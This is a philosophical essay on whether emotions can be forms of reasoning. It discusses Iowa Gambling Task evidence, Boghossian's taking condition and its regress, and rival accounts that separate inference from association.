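The early studies were small, and some of their samples overlapped. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 studies covering 994 brain-injured people and 1,194 controls. The injured people scored 0.57 standard deviations lower on average. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly 72% of controls did better than the average injured person.

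However, the smaller studies tended to report larger differences, which often happens when researchers don't publish disappointing results. After Moore and colleagues corrected for this, the estimated difference fell to 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 in the controls' favour to 0.20 in the injured people's favour. The true difference could be zero. Such corrections are unreliable when studies vary as much as these did, so the result casts doubt on the difference but doesn't refute it.

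Moore and colleagues also had too little information to test whether the location of the injury matters, and the hypothesis depends on that. Individual studies have had conflicting results. In one, 27 patients with vmPFC damage chose 2 more bad cards than good ones on average, while 32 controls chose about 11 more good than bad. The scores of 29 patients with damage higher up and further out in the prefrontal cortex did not differ reliably from the controls'. In another study, 15 patients with prefrontal damage did no worse than 30 controls.

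The task also has only low to moderate retest reliability. The same person can score quite differently on two occasions, partly because the game is no longer new to someone who has worked it out. The task is therefore a poor basis for strong conclusions about any one person's decision-making. These doubts about the card game don't apply to the problems Elliot and Tammy Myers had in daily life, which are a different kind of evidence.

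### Needing emotion and reasoning with it

Even if Damasio is right that people can't make good decisions without emotional signals, it doesn't follow that emotion is reasoning. Emotion could be a constituent of reasoning, which means it is part of the process, or only an enabling condition, which has to be in place for the process to happen. If you are doing long division on paper at night, you will have to stop if the light goes out, and you will go wrong if you forget to carry a 3. Carrying the 3 is a step in the calculation, but the light is not. Reasoning can fail when either a constituent or an enabling condition is missing, so failures after brain damage don't show which one emotion is.

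It is also hard to tell which function a patient has lost. Maia and McClelland point out that vmPFC damage in humans affects a region that anatomists divide into nearly a dozen areas. A patient might lose bodily reactions because of damage to one area and the ability to change course because of damage to the area next to it. Researchers have already separated similar functions in the amygdala, where one part is involved in automatic responses and another in controlling learned actions. Evidence from brain damage, like the imaging evidence, can therefore make two functions look like one because the areas involved are close together.

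One way to tell whether a feeling is a constituent of reasoning or only an enabling condition is to ask what it contributes and whether something else could contribute it. Some of the patients knew deck B was bad and still chose it. If they had lacked only a feeling that the deck was bad, knowing it was bad should have been enough for them to choose well. So these patients, at least, had the right conclusion about the deck but may have lacked whatever makes a conclusion affect a person's choices.

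A defender of the overlap argument could reply that reasoning about what to do continues until you have decided, and that feeling belongs to this last stage. May cites research suggesting that the vmPFC is less a source of gut feelings than a place where the brain weighs them against other considerations. If so, feelings are inputs to practical reasoning and not just a condition that enables it. But they are still distinct from the weighing, just as a witness's testimony is distinct from the jury's deliberation about it.

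The philosopher Patricia Greenspan agrees that emotions can help people reason by directing their attention, but she makes the stronger claim that they are also integral to practical reasoning, because they provide reasons for action. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to lend money to her brother, whom she resents for never repaying the last loan. On Greenspan's account, the woman's resentment presents him as having wronged her, which is a reason to refuse or to ask for written terms. The resentment is also unpleasant, which gives her a further reason to deal with the situation.

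If Greenspan is right, the resentment is part of the woman's reasoning and not just its trigger. But it contributes a premise, or a fact that she should take into account, and she still has to get from there to a decision about the loan. The discomfort in particular could be a reason without being a thought, as a headache can be a reason to leave a party. Greenspan replies that the evaluation and the discomfort reinforce each other and work as a single reason. That makes emotion more important in practical reasoning, but it doesn't make emotion an inference.

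Bechara and colleagues note that in certain tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people. If so, the general claim that practical reasoning needs emotion is too strong.

### De Sousa's hypothesis about relevance

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa hypothesizes that emotions have a different role, which is to solve what he calls the philosophers' frame problem. People know a huge number of things, most of them irrelevant to any given decision, and they need a way to ignore the irrelevant ones without first calling each to mind to check it. De Sousa suggests that emotions make some things stand out, which limits the information people consider, the inferences they draw and the options they choose among. He thinks emotions do this by temporarily imitating perception, which can be encapsulated, meaning unaffected by what the person knows.

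Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, gives three reasons why reason alone could not do this. Checking every piece of information would be too demanding. It would also take too long, for example when you are facing a mugger. If the possible inferences are infinite, nobody could ever check them all.

Majeed agrees that emotions direct attention but thinks de Sousa is wrong about how. Emotions feel good or bad and present things as good or bad, and that is enough to make some things stand out. Fear does this whether or not background knowledge influenced it. Encapsulation can make the process faster and save a little effort, but it mainly stops people from overriding their emotions. In Majeed's example, someone who believes in appreciating beauty wherever possible walks down a dark alley and hears a strange noise. Despite this belief, her fear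 makes her attend to the noise and not to the lovely reflection of a streetlamp on the wet pavement. The same mechanism can do harm, as when a jealous man can't ignore the slightest hint of infidelity even though his jealousy is ruining his relationship.

On this account, the woman's fear determines what she will reason about, which looks like an enabling condition for reasoning. But picking out what matters can also be a large part of reasoning well. Good detectives often stand out because they see that a detail is important, and we would normally credit them with reasoning. Whether the selection counts as reasoning may depend on how it happens. Majeed says that people acquire their emotional biases through evolution and culture. If the woman's fear is simply the result of such a bias, it doesn't involve working out that the noise is important. If it also depends on what she knows about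 this alley, it is more like the detective's judgment.

The gambling task doesn't test de Sousa's hypothesis, because the experimenter has already narrowed the players' options to four. Tammy Myers's days on the sofa fit the hypothesis better, but she may have narrowed down her options without trouble and felt no desire to pursue any of them.

### May's case for moral rationalism

May uses evidence from the same patients in an argument about moral judgement. Moral rationalists think moral judgement depends fundamentally on reasoning. Sentimentalists think it depends on emotions such as compassion and indignation, in a way that judgements about geography or mathematics do not. May argues that the entanglement of reasoning and feeling in the brain fits rationalism at least as well as sentimentalism.

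The first step of the argument is that affect is involved in all kinds of thinking, so its presence in moral thinking does not make morality special. People with Capgras syndrome, for instance, tend to lack the usual feeling of familiarity when they see someone they love, and conclude that an impostor has taken the person's place. Feeling apparently helps people recognise faces, which is not a moral task.

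Second, moral judgement uses general abilities. In experiments by Liane Young and colleagues, people read about a woman called Grace who puts a white powder in her friend's coffee. In one version she thinks it is poison, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. The temporoparietal junction, a brain region people use to work out what others are thinking, is especially active when they judge such failed attempts. When the researchers disrupted this region with magnetic pulses, people judged the attempts less harshly. People also work out what others are thinking when they learn to dance with a partner or intimidate an opponent at football, so May sees moral judgement as ordinary reasoning about a particular subject.

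May argues that psychopaths' reasoning is impaired as well as their emotions, which makes psychopathy weaker evidence for sentimentalism than it was supposed to be. Psychopaths are typically callous and remorseless, and some have trouble telling moral rules from conventions. Many writers have concluded that psychopaths reason well enough and fail to understand right and wrong because they lack the emotions. But psychopaths also tend to have poor attention, delusions of grandeur and difficulty learning from punishment. One burglar showed poor judgment as well as cruelty when he beat an elderly man unconscious and then took a nap on the sofa, where the police found him.

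Because these problems occur together, we cannot tell from psychopathy which of them is responsible for the moral failure. This is enough for May to argue that psychopathy isn't evidence for sentimentalism, but it doesn't make psychopathy evidence for rationalism. The problems also begin early in life. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, studied two adults with prefrontal damage from before they were 16 months old. Both had severely impaired social behaviour despite normal basic cognitive abilities. If a child needs emotional reactions to learn right from wrong, emotion is an enabling condition for acquiring moral understanding, and the adult might still be able to use that understanding without it.

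Sentimentalists have a better reply if they focus on May's twinges of affect rather than full emotions. Perhaps without these small signals nothing would seem good or bad to us, and we could not judge what to do. May answers that affect is not specific to such judgements, and that valuing is not enough for a moral judgement. A wildfire, for example, is bad but not morally wrong. To judge that something is morally wrong, a person also has to apply a rule or something like it.

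This answer shows that feeling is not sufficient for moral judgement, but sentimentalists can still say that it is necessary in a special way. A twinge might keep you interested in a mathematical problem without being part of what you conclude, whereas feeling might supply the idea of badness itself when you judge that cruelty is bad. Feeling could then be present in all thinking and still do something in moral thinking that it doesn't do elsewhere. The brain evidence May cites does not rule this out, and May allows that newer forms of sentimentalism may fit the data as well.

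Neither side has to claim that emotion is a form of reasoning. In May's account, twinges of feeling aid inference, and full moral emotions often result from it. Sentimentalists who think feeling supplies the idea of badness give feeling a larger role, but they still treat it as a source of something to reason with.

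## Accounts that require the thinker to see the support

A person can know the premises of an argument without reasoning from them. For example, someone can know that it rained last night and that rain makes the streets wet, but never conclude that the streets are wet. Some philosophers think that to reason, a person must also appreciate that the premises support the conclusion. If they are right, an emotion can be a piece of reasoning only if the person who has it appreciates this kind of support.

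### The taking condition

The German logician Gottlob Frege described inferring as making a judgement because we are aware that other truths justify it. The philosopher Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, develops this remark with an example. He wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly.

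The first two thoughts cause the third, but one thought can cause another without the thinker inferring it. Boghossian borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga, in which a man sees Aline, drops his coffee in surprise and then believes that his shirt is stained. His belief that he saw Aline helps cause his belief about the shirt, but he doesn't infer one from the other.

The detour through the coffee might be the problem in that case, so Boghossian adds a case without a detour. A habitually depressed man often thinks "I am having so much fun", and this leads him straight to thinking "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought causes the second, but only by bringing it to mind. The man isn't inferring, because he doesn't treat having fun as evidence of suffering. It would be poor evidence, but as Boghossian points out in *Reasoning and Reflection* (2016),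 that isn't the problem, since people can infer badly.

Boghossian proposes the taking condition, under which a person infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. This condition is looser than Frege's description, which would make bad reasoning impossible. The premises can be false and the support imaginary, as long as the thinker accepts the premises and takes the support to be real.

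Requiring the thinker to see the support would explain several things about inference. We blame people for jumping to conclusions but not for digesting badly, which makes sense if inferring is something a person does in light of what they think follows from what. A mathematician should be troubled to learn that her premises only make her conclusion probable, while a scientist need not be, because they take their premises to give different kinds of support. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the standard axioms of arithmetic, but it seems that no ordinary person could infer it from them in a single step, even recklessly. According to Boghossian, this is because nobody can see the support without going through the proof.

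Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, doubts that the example of the depressed man supports Boghossian's view. The man presumably believed all along that the world is full of suffering, and the thought of fun just reminded him, which would be enough to explain why he made no inference. Smithies also argues that taking one thing to support another could itself set off a mere association. If the man mistakenly took his fun to be evidence of suffering, and this somehow caused him to believe that he is the King of Spain, he would not have inferred that either. Boghossian accepts that the taking has to cause the conclusion "in the right way", but does not say what that way is. His condition is therefore at most one of the requirements for inference.

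### From automatic processing to deliberate reasoning

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and effortless, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Boghossian puts the rain example between them and calls it "System 1.5", because it is conscious and voluntary but quick and easy. His *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) extends this into a list of everything that people call inference.

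| Case | Example | Inference, for Boghossian? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | A calculator works out a sum | No |
| Sub-personal systems | The visual system produces a scene with depth | No |
| Non-human animals | A plover stops feigning a broken wing at a walker who has proved harmless | No |
| 1.25 | A child playing hide-and-seek sees a friend's bicycle against a tree and concludes that she is hiding elsewhere | Yes |
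| 1.5 | An adult concludes that the streets are wet | Yes |
| 1.75 | Someone asks what follows from a belief and sees that a conclusion does, but can't name the principle | Yes |
| 2.0 | Someone does the same and knows the principle | Yes |

Boghossian bases his account of inference on what we care about when we assess people's beliefs. He says that a person who makes an inference makes the premises their reason for believing the conclusion. We can then judge whether the reason is good, and hold the person responsible for reasoning well or badly. We don't hold anyone responsible for what their visual system does, and Boghossian doubts that a plover could have chosen to do otherwise. He allows that a broader notion of inference may suit animals, machines and the visual system. So someone can call appraisal an inference in Helmholtz's sense without disagreeing with him, but they can't assume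 that appraisal is also something we do and are responsible for.

The taking is easy to find at level 2.0. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019), Boghossian describes someone who considers a belief, asks what follows from it, is struck by an answer, and accepts it only after checking that it is plausible. Nothing like this seems to happen in the wet-streets example. Boghossian replies that the taking is still there but has become tacit. Similarly, people who move into a building with a lift think at first about which buttons to press. After a month they press them while thinking about something else, but what they learned still guides them, and they recall it when the lift goes to the wrong floor.

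Smithies objects that some thinkers could not have even a tacit view about support. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to have worked out who is there, but probably has no concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian suspects that children acquire a rough version of this concept around age three or four, though he admits he doesn't know the research.

Tacit taking also makes the condition harder to apply to emotions, most of which arise quickly. If a taking can guide someone without their noticing, a frightened person may have reasoned even if they noticed no reasoning.

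### The regress

The main objection to the taking condition goes back to a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Suppose that taking is a belief. The thinker in the rain example then has three beliefs:

1. There was rain during the night.
2. If there was rain during the night, the streets are wet now.
3. Beliefs 1 and 2 support the conclusion that the streets are wet.

She still has to use the third belief. Going from "these premises are true, and they support this conclusion" to the conclusion looks like another inference. The taking condition then requires her to take beliefs 1, 2 and 3 together to support the conclusion. That gives her a fourth belief to use, and so on without end. Boghossian calls this the egress regress.

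A second regress, which he calls the ingress regress, concerns how she got the third belief. If she inferred it, that inference needed its own taking, and if she inferred that taking too, she needed another. She would have to finish an infinite series of inferences before she could conclude anything about the streets.

One reply is that the belief about support is a background belief, not a premise. Boghossian defended this reply in 2016, though he had pointed out a difficulty with it in 2012. A premise differs from a background belief because the conclusion is based on the premise, but this relation between premise and conclusion is what a theory of inference has to explain.

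By 2018 he preferred to say that taking rests on intuition. The thinker has a vivid impression that whenever premises like these are true, the conclusion is too. She doesn't infer this impression from anything, so the ingress regress never starts. He answers the egress regress by comparing her to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. When it does, the player hits one, apparently without inferring that he should.

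Smithies thinks the tennis player does infer. The player has to combine his intention with the belief that the ball is coming to his left, and the result has the form of an inference even though he has no time to think it through. Smithies also finds a tension between Boghossian's two main ideas, intuition and tacit taking. An intuition can justify an inference without needing justification itself because it is a conscious experience, but a tacit taking is not conscious. This tension seems to me the more serious problem, because Boghossian needs tacit taking to account for ordinary quick inferences and intuition to stop the regress.

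Other philosophers have looked for a different state in which a thinker could take premises to support a conclusion. *Inferential Seemings*, a paper about the state in which a conclusion seems to follow from its premises, finds no fully satisfactory account of that state in the literature. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, cites a more general objection by Eric Marcus. If an inference is in order only when the thinker accepts that its premises support its conclusion, then this acceptance will need the same kind of backing as the inference did, whether we call it a belief, an intuition or something else. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, require much less for implicit taking. They think a thinker does this simply by moving between thoughts under rules built into the mind.

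Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, concludes that we should drop the condition. He argues that if a taking represents something general, such as that any step of a certain form is sound, the thinker has to recognise that her step has that form and apply the general point to it, which is another inference. If it represents something specific, such as that this very step is sound, she also needs another inference, because people can make endlessly many new inferences and would have to derive each specific taking from general knowledge. So at some point the mind has to move properly from one state to another without any taking, and Wright sees no reason why an ordinary inference could not be a move of this kind.

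In place of the condition, Wright suggests that someone infers a conclusion when her reason for accepting it is that she accepts the premises. He compares this to a woman who wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge and goes to the kitchen. Her desire and belief fully explain why she went. She didn't also need to think they were good reasons for going.

This view is simpler but incomplete, as Wright himself says. He has no account of what it is to do something for a reason. He also thinks people must mostly follow the basic rules of inference to have beliefs at all, which makes persistent mistakes puzzling. Some people regularly argue that if it rained, the streets are wet, that it didn't rain, and that the streets are therefore dry, even though someone may have washed them. They seem to be inferring, but no basic rule requires that step. Accounts that don't require taking also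 tend to count more processes as reasoning, perhaps including some emotional ones.

### A feeling that the step is sound

Wright's argument works best against takings that a thinker has to apply like a rule, and a feeling might not need to be applied that way. Shea's *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* starts from research on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is mostly moving, how sure they feel is a fairly good guide to whether they are right. People also often feel that they know a name before they can recall it.

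Similar feelings occur in reasoning. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5 cents. In problems like this, the more strongly the first answer feels right, the less people think about it further.

Shea proposes that people also have a feeling about the step from premises to conclusion, which he calls a feeling of reliability. He compares two arguments about coloured cards:

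- If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top. So it is red at the bottom.
- If the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom. So it is not blue at the top.

Both are valid, but most people find the first easier, and Shea suggests that it also feels more reliable. People carry on when this feeling of reliability is strong, and are more likely to hesitate, check or look for more information when it is weak. According to Shea, the depressed man's second thought comes without any sense that it follows from his first.

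He thinks experience shapes the feeling. People learn which kinds of steps lead to contradictions, disappointed expectations or puzzled looks from others. For instance, it seems obvious that for any description there is a set of all the things that fit it. Philosophy students learn that this assumption leads to contradictions, and afterwards they are warier of making it.

A feeling of this kind could stop the regress because the thinker doesn't have to infer anything from it. It has no detailed content such as "these premises support this conclusion", and it can be the same for quite different inferences. It doesn't need a justification of its own either. Shea thinks we should judge it only by how well it tracks which steps are reliable, which is probably not very well but well enough to be useful. It also requires no concept of support, so toddlers and animals might have it.

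Melis combines such feelings with a requirement on how the thinker would behave in other circumstances. In an example adapted from Errol Lord, Sam concludes that Real Madrid lost because Barcelona won. Barcelona's win is a good reason for the conclusion, since the two teams were playing each other. But Sam hates Real Madrid and would have drawn that conclusion from almost any premise. Someone who really takes the premises to support the conclusion would not draw it from premises that did not reasonably support it. If they came to doubt a premise, they would give up the conclusion unless they had other grounds for it.

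That is how an observer could recognise what Melis considers an unreflective kind of taking. For the thinker, it is a feeling of being right or unsure. Melis cites experiments in which people and other animals sorted patterns into dense and sparse. They got a reward for a correct answer and a time-out for a wrong one, but they could also skip a trial, and they mainly skipped the borderline patterns. A feeling of uncertainty could explain this even if the subjects had no thoughts about being uncertain. Melis suggests that such feelings also guide inference, for example when an ape sees that one cup is empty and looks for food in the other.

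### Feeling in reasoning and emotion as reasoning

If inference requires people to take their premises to support the conclusion, and they do so through a feeling of reliability, then feeling is part of reasoning. That would be a stronger claim than the brain-damage studies support, and it would apply to reasoning about cards as much as to reasoning about danger.

But it would not make emotion a form of reasoning. The feeling of reliability is about a step in thought, while the hiker's fear is about a bear. The two kinds of feeling can vary independently. Someone waiting for a biopsy result may be terrified of having cancer while thinking the evidence for it is weak. An accountant may be sure that a column adds up to 412 and not care. The feeling of reliability is closer to May's twinges of affect than to fear or anger, and even if such a twinge helps to make a step an inference, it is only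 part of that inference.

Shea is more cautious and leaves open whether the feeling is part of what makes a step an inference. He says the premises set off the tendency to draw the conclusion, and the feeling then strengthens or weakens that tendency. If the feeling does nothing else, it may only monitor the reasoning, influencing it without being part of it.

The evidence for even the cautious claim is indirect. Most of the relevant experiments measured how people felt about their answers, and those feelings depend largely on how easily the answer came to mind and how familiar it was. They also seem to depend somewhat on whether the argument is valid. If researchers held ease and plausibility constant and found that the feelings no longer varied with validity, there would be little reason to believe in a separate feeling of reliability.

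The depressed man could provide another test. His gloomy second thought is a habit, so it presumably comes easily. If easy steps tend to feel reliable, this thought should feel reliable too. Shea can reply that experience has not taught the man to trust it. But if well-rehearsed associations turned out to feel as sound as inferences, the feeling could not be what distinguishes the two.

If people could infer without the feeling, that would also count against the stronger claim. Researchers have already altered people's confidence in what they see by intervening in the brain mechanisms behind that confidence, and they could try something similar with reasoning. They would have to remove the feeling rather than weaken it, since Shea allows for inferences that feel shaky. Smithies describes what may be an everyday case, in which you go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel tomorrow's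 bike ride because of the forecast and wake up knowing that she will. If you inferred this in your sleep, you probably had no feeling about the step. Shea accepts that unconscious inferences would lack the feeling, but doubts that they would be things the person does.

Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, accepts the taking condition but argues that a taking must be something we can criticise as irrational. Tom, for example, believes that demons mark people who will soon die with spots on the face. He sees spots on Bob's face and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a symptom of advanced disease, so they are evidence for his conclusion. Tom's mistake lies in his reason for taking them as evidence. Valaris argues that a mere seeming can't be rational or irrational, so it can't contain that mistake, and the same would apply to a feeling. Shea could answer that the irrational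 part is Tom's belief in demons, which is a premise or a background belief, and that the feeling itself need not be irrational. I think this answer works in Tom's case, so the lack of direct evidence is the bigger problem for the proposal.

### A simple fear and a considered resentment

A woman swimming in a murky lake feels something brush against her leg and is instantly afraid. By Boghossian's standard, her fear looks more like an output of her visual system than like his conclusion about the streets. She didn't infer from the touch that she was in danger, and nobody would accuse her of jumping to conclusions.

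Boghossian could say that a tacit taking guided her. Her explaining afterwards that there are pike in the lake might support this, but people often invent reasons for what they have already done or felt. Melis's requirement gives us a better test. If the same touch would have frightened her just as much in a clear, empty swimming pool, she wasn't responding to evidence of danger. If she would have been less frightened there, something in her may have moved from the touch to the danger in a way that was sensitive to the evidence. Even then, the taking would be a sense that the touch indicated danger, while her fear would be a response to the danger.

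A man learns that his sister has sold their late mother's piano without asking him. At first he assumes she needed money in a hurry. Then he remembers that she phoned him about the curtains and again about some plates. He asks himself why she would check with him about those and not about the piano, and concludes that she knew he would refuse. He decides she has wronged him, and he resents it.

His thinking about the phone calls easily meets the taking condition and belongs near the top of Boghossian's list. If he is wrong, his sister can fairly complain that he was too quick to think badly of her. But the conclusion he inferred is that she wronged him. His resentment might be a further conclusion or only an effect of that one.

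The man's resentment could rest on a reason without being a conclusion. Smithies points out that a child can be sad for the reason that she has lost a toy without thinking of the loss as a reason to be sad. He treats inference as only one way people respond to reasons, alongside choosing an ice cream because they like it or believing that the sky is blue because it looks blue. The man may go further than the child and think, "She went behind my back, so I have every right to be angry." He then takes her conduct to support his anger. But Boghossian's condition covers steps that end in accepting something, as in a belief or a supposition, so it applies to the man's resentment only if resenting his sister is at least partly a way of accepting that she wronged him.

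## Accounts that ask less of inference

People draw most everyday conclusions without considering whether the premises support them. Philosophers who reject the taking condition usually count these conclusions as inferences anyway. They need another way to distinguish inferring from merely having one thought after another, and they have proposed at least four.

Two cases help to compare the proposals. In the first, someone reads the word "salt" and "pepper" comes to mind by association, because the two words have so often gone together. Psychologists call this priming. In the second, which is Boghossian's example, someone concludes from last night's rain that the streets are wet. Logicians call this form of argument modus ponens (if P then Q; P; so Q). Any account of inference should include the second case, and most philosophers would want it to exclude the first.

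### Inference without self-awareness

In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel argues that people can infer without knowing what they are responding to. In one of her examples, you are listening to a post office clerk help another customer, and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expression and the way she handles the packages, but you couldn't say so or state any rule that connects these things with kindness.

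Siegel thinks this is an inference because how reasonable your belief is depends on what you drew it from and how well that supports it. She takes this dependence to be the hallmark of inference. If the clerk handles every package gently out of habit, her gentleness is poor evidence of kindness, and your belief is less reasonable because you relied on it.

Someone who accepts the taking condition could reply that you did take the clerk's manner as evidence, without being able to tell. Siegel considers two versions of this reply. In the first, you think only that something about the clerk shows that she is kind. But that vague thought didn't lead you to your conclusion, because her voice and expression produced both. In the second, you unconsciously take her voice and expression as evidence. That could have led you to the conclusion, but Siegel finds it hard to say what it adds to your having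 responded to them. This objection is weaker than the first, since it shows at most that the unconscious state is unnecessary.

Siegel does not count association as inference. Suppose you notice that it is getting dark and remember that you need lightbulbs, only because you associate darkness with light. You are responding to the concept of darkness, not to the information that it is dark. Similarly, in the salt case, both "The soup needs salt" and "The soup does not need salt" can make you think of pepper. But if you replace "it rained" with "it did not rain", you lose your reason to conclude that the streets are wet. Siegel's account therefore gives the expected answer in both test cases.

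It also distinguishes a bad inference from a failure to infer. In a virtual-reality experiment by Triesch and colleagues, people had to pick tall yellow blocks off a moving belt and put them to one side. After they picked up a block, it shrank. Many people were looking straight at it and still put it with the tall ones. Assuming they saw the change, they had evidence that the block was short and didn't respond to it at all. Someone who responded to the evidence but wrongly dismissed it and concluded that the block was tall would have made a bad inference.

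The account's main weakness is that Siegel doesn't define the kind of response that makes a step an inference, and she doubts that we can explain it in other psychological terms. This leaves some cases unsettled. Boghossian presents his depressed man as someone who clearly isn't inferring. Siegel replies that the example lacks detail and that in many natural ways of filling it in, the man does infer that there is much suffering in the world, perhaps from the thought that his having fun is an anomaly.

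### Rules built into the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set aside the question of whether a conclusion is justified and ask what kind of mental step an inference is. They call the basic kind a bare inferential transition, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. The thoughts at both ends are sentence-like, which means that they have definite parts. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into words, and if you cut it in the middle of a word the pieces mean nothing. You can cut a picture of a banana anywhere, and each piece will still show part of the scene.
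2. The mind is built so that, other things being equal, a thought with one logical structure leads to a thought with another. The structure triggers the step, whatever the thoughts are about.
3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

The thinker doesn't have to know the rule or have any attitude towards it. Her mind only has to work in the way the rule describes, so the rule never becomes another premise and the regress doesn't start.

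In one of their examples, you are so absorbed in a book that you don't consciously notice your front door open and shut. A moment later you find yourself believing that your roommate is home. She is rarely there, and your landlord lets himself in more often, but you know he is abroad. If you were only associating the sound with whoever usually makes it, you would think of the landlord. You seem to have used your knowledge that he is abroad without being aware of it.

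Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues that is close to the two test cases. People read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. Then p appeared for a twentieth of a second, between other images that kept people from consciously seeing it. This made q easier to process. When q appeared instead, p became no easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. Simple priming should have helped in both directions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that associations normally run both ways, although reading p before q might create one that only runs forwards.

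They also propose a practical test, which is to see what changes the step. If you learned that bananas are red and that someone had tricked you, you would stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. An association doesn't respond to evidence like this. If a bizarre experiment had led you to associate the American president with the explosion of the sun, learning that they are unrelated wouldn't break the link, but repeatedly encountering each without the other might. By this test, "salt" leading to "pepper" is an association, while the conclusion about the streets is an inference.

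Some mental steps are neither inferences nor associations. If a mind were built to go straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet", Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not call this an inference, because the rule would be about rain and not about logical form. They say the same of some early stages of vision. They also mention a possible innate link between spiders and fear, which would not be an association in the psychologist's sense if experience couldn't weaken it. By their definition it would not be an inference either, since a rule about spiders is not a rule of logic. So to show that a fear is an inference, one has to rule out a built-in response as well as an association.

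Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account has more trouble with bad reasoning. They treat a genuine mistake in inference as a malfunction, caused by interference from another mental system or by something at a lower level, such as a blow to the head. They treat other apparent mistakes as associations. Neither description seems right for someone who calmly argues that it didn't rain, so the streets must be dry. They suspect that the mind's logic differs from textbook logic, so they could say that this person is following a rule that logicians reject, but they would then have to say which rule.

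### Judgements of similarity

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues, against the traditional view, that animals without language can infer rationally, even though they may not have sentence-like thoughts. He holds that practical inference is basically categorisation, or working out what kind of thing or situation one is dealing with. An animal can do this by judging how similar the present case is to others.

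Suppose an ape that cracks nuts with stones can't find one and picks up a heavy block of wood. On Buckner's account, the ape could have inferred that the block will work from its similarity to the stones in weight and hardness. For this to be rational from the ape's point of view, the comparison has to depend on its reasons for acting. If it wanted something to sit on, different features would matter. It also has to compare features that matter in its environment, so an ape that chose a grey sponge because the stones were grey would have inferred badly. Buckner also thinks that animals can have some control over these judgements even though they can't see how they arrive at them. An ape that grabbed every stone-sized object, whatever it wanted, would not be inferring.

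Buckner's account excludes the salt case, since a reader who thinks of "pepper" isn't categorising anything in order to decide what to do. Modus ponens is harder to fit in. Someone who has often seen wet streets after a rainy night could judge that this morning is another case of the same kind. But people can also reason by modus ponens about unfamiliar subjects, such as the coloured cards in Shea's examples, where they have no similar cases to rely on. Similarity therefore explains only some inferences, though this isn't a counterexample to Buckner's account, which is meant to explain how thinkers without language could infer.

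### What suits the organism

Laukaityte and Colombo define inference the most broadly of the four, as a "rationally evaluable" transition between representations. They judge a transition by how well it uses the regularities in the organism's environment, given the organism's goals and current state, rather than by a logician's standards. Speed and economy count in its favour. They accept that this removes the boundary between inferring what is true and inferring what to do, and they see that as an advantage because, outside formal logic, people usually infer for some practical purpose.

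The definition is broad, but it would still exclude the reflex that narrows your pupils in bright light, because a narrower pupil doesn't represent anything.

Modus ponens counts as inference, but the ecological standard is an odd way to judge it. Someone who stays in bed all day can validly deduce that the streets are wet and gain nothing from it. By the same standard, a person in a place with many snakes could be doing well to take every rustle in the grass for a snake, despite having poor evidence each time. Laukaityte and Colombo don't expect logicians to change how they assess valid arguments, so they may accept two standards.

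The salt case is a more serious problem. A cook who thinks of pepper whenever she thinks of salt will forget the pepper less often. This transition from one representation to another is quick and useful and takes little effort, so it seems to meet the definition.

### Whether the definition is too wide

Laukaityte and Colombo anticipate the objection that they have confused inference with association, and they answer it with their continuum. A transition's place on it depends on the kind of system, the information the system uses and the purpose of the result. They could therefore place the cook's thought of pepper closer to inference than the same thought in someone reading a list of words.

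Research on animals gives this reply some support. Comparative psychologists have traditionally attributed an animal's behaviour to association unless association can't explain it. Melis describes two signs they use to identify inference. The animal succeeds on its first attempt instead of improving gradually, and it does better when it can understand what causes what than when it has to learn an arbitrary regularity.

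These signs have not ended the argument. Srećković, in *Affective Representations between Association and Cognition*, describes a decades-long dispute in which one side designs a task that no associative model should be able to pass, and the other extends its model until it passes. Some of these models are so complex and flexible that it is hard to say whether they are still merely associative. Buckner has suggested that they might be lower-level descriptions of how cognition works.

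The justification of beliefs may involve similar borderline cases. *Varieties of Inference?* (Malmgren, 2018) describes beliefs that seem justified but don't fit neatly into either the inferential or the non-inferential category.

The continuum is a good answer to anyone who insists on a sharp boundary, but borderline cases don't remove a distinction. Buckner's suggestion also doesn't put association and inference on the same scale. If it is right, a network of associative links could be arranged so that the whole network follows modus ponens, and association and inference would describe one process at different levels. The test cases would still differ, because the conclusion about the streets would change when the evidence changed, while the thought of pepper would change only with repeated experience.

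Paul Bello's objection is about agency. The same continuum is supposed to cover agency as well as association, but I don't think one line can represent both. Suppose a woman has forgotten a name and goes through the alphabet, hoping that a letter will remind her. She is searching consciously and on purpose, but if the name comes, it comes by association. The people in Reverberi's experiment seem to have taken a logical step without knowing it. She is nearer than they are to the inferential end in agency but further from it in logic.

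In *Rethinking Inference*, Newen and Srećković (2024) classify transitions by how independent they are of context, the format of the representations and the type of perspective involved. These dimensions can capture differences that a single scale would miss, but none of them obviously measures agency.

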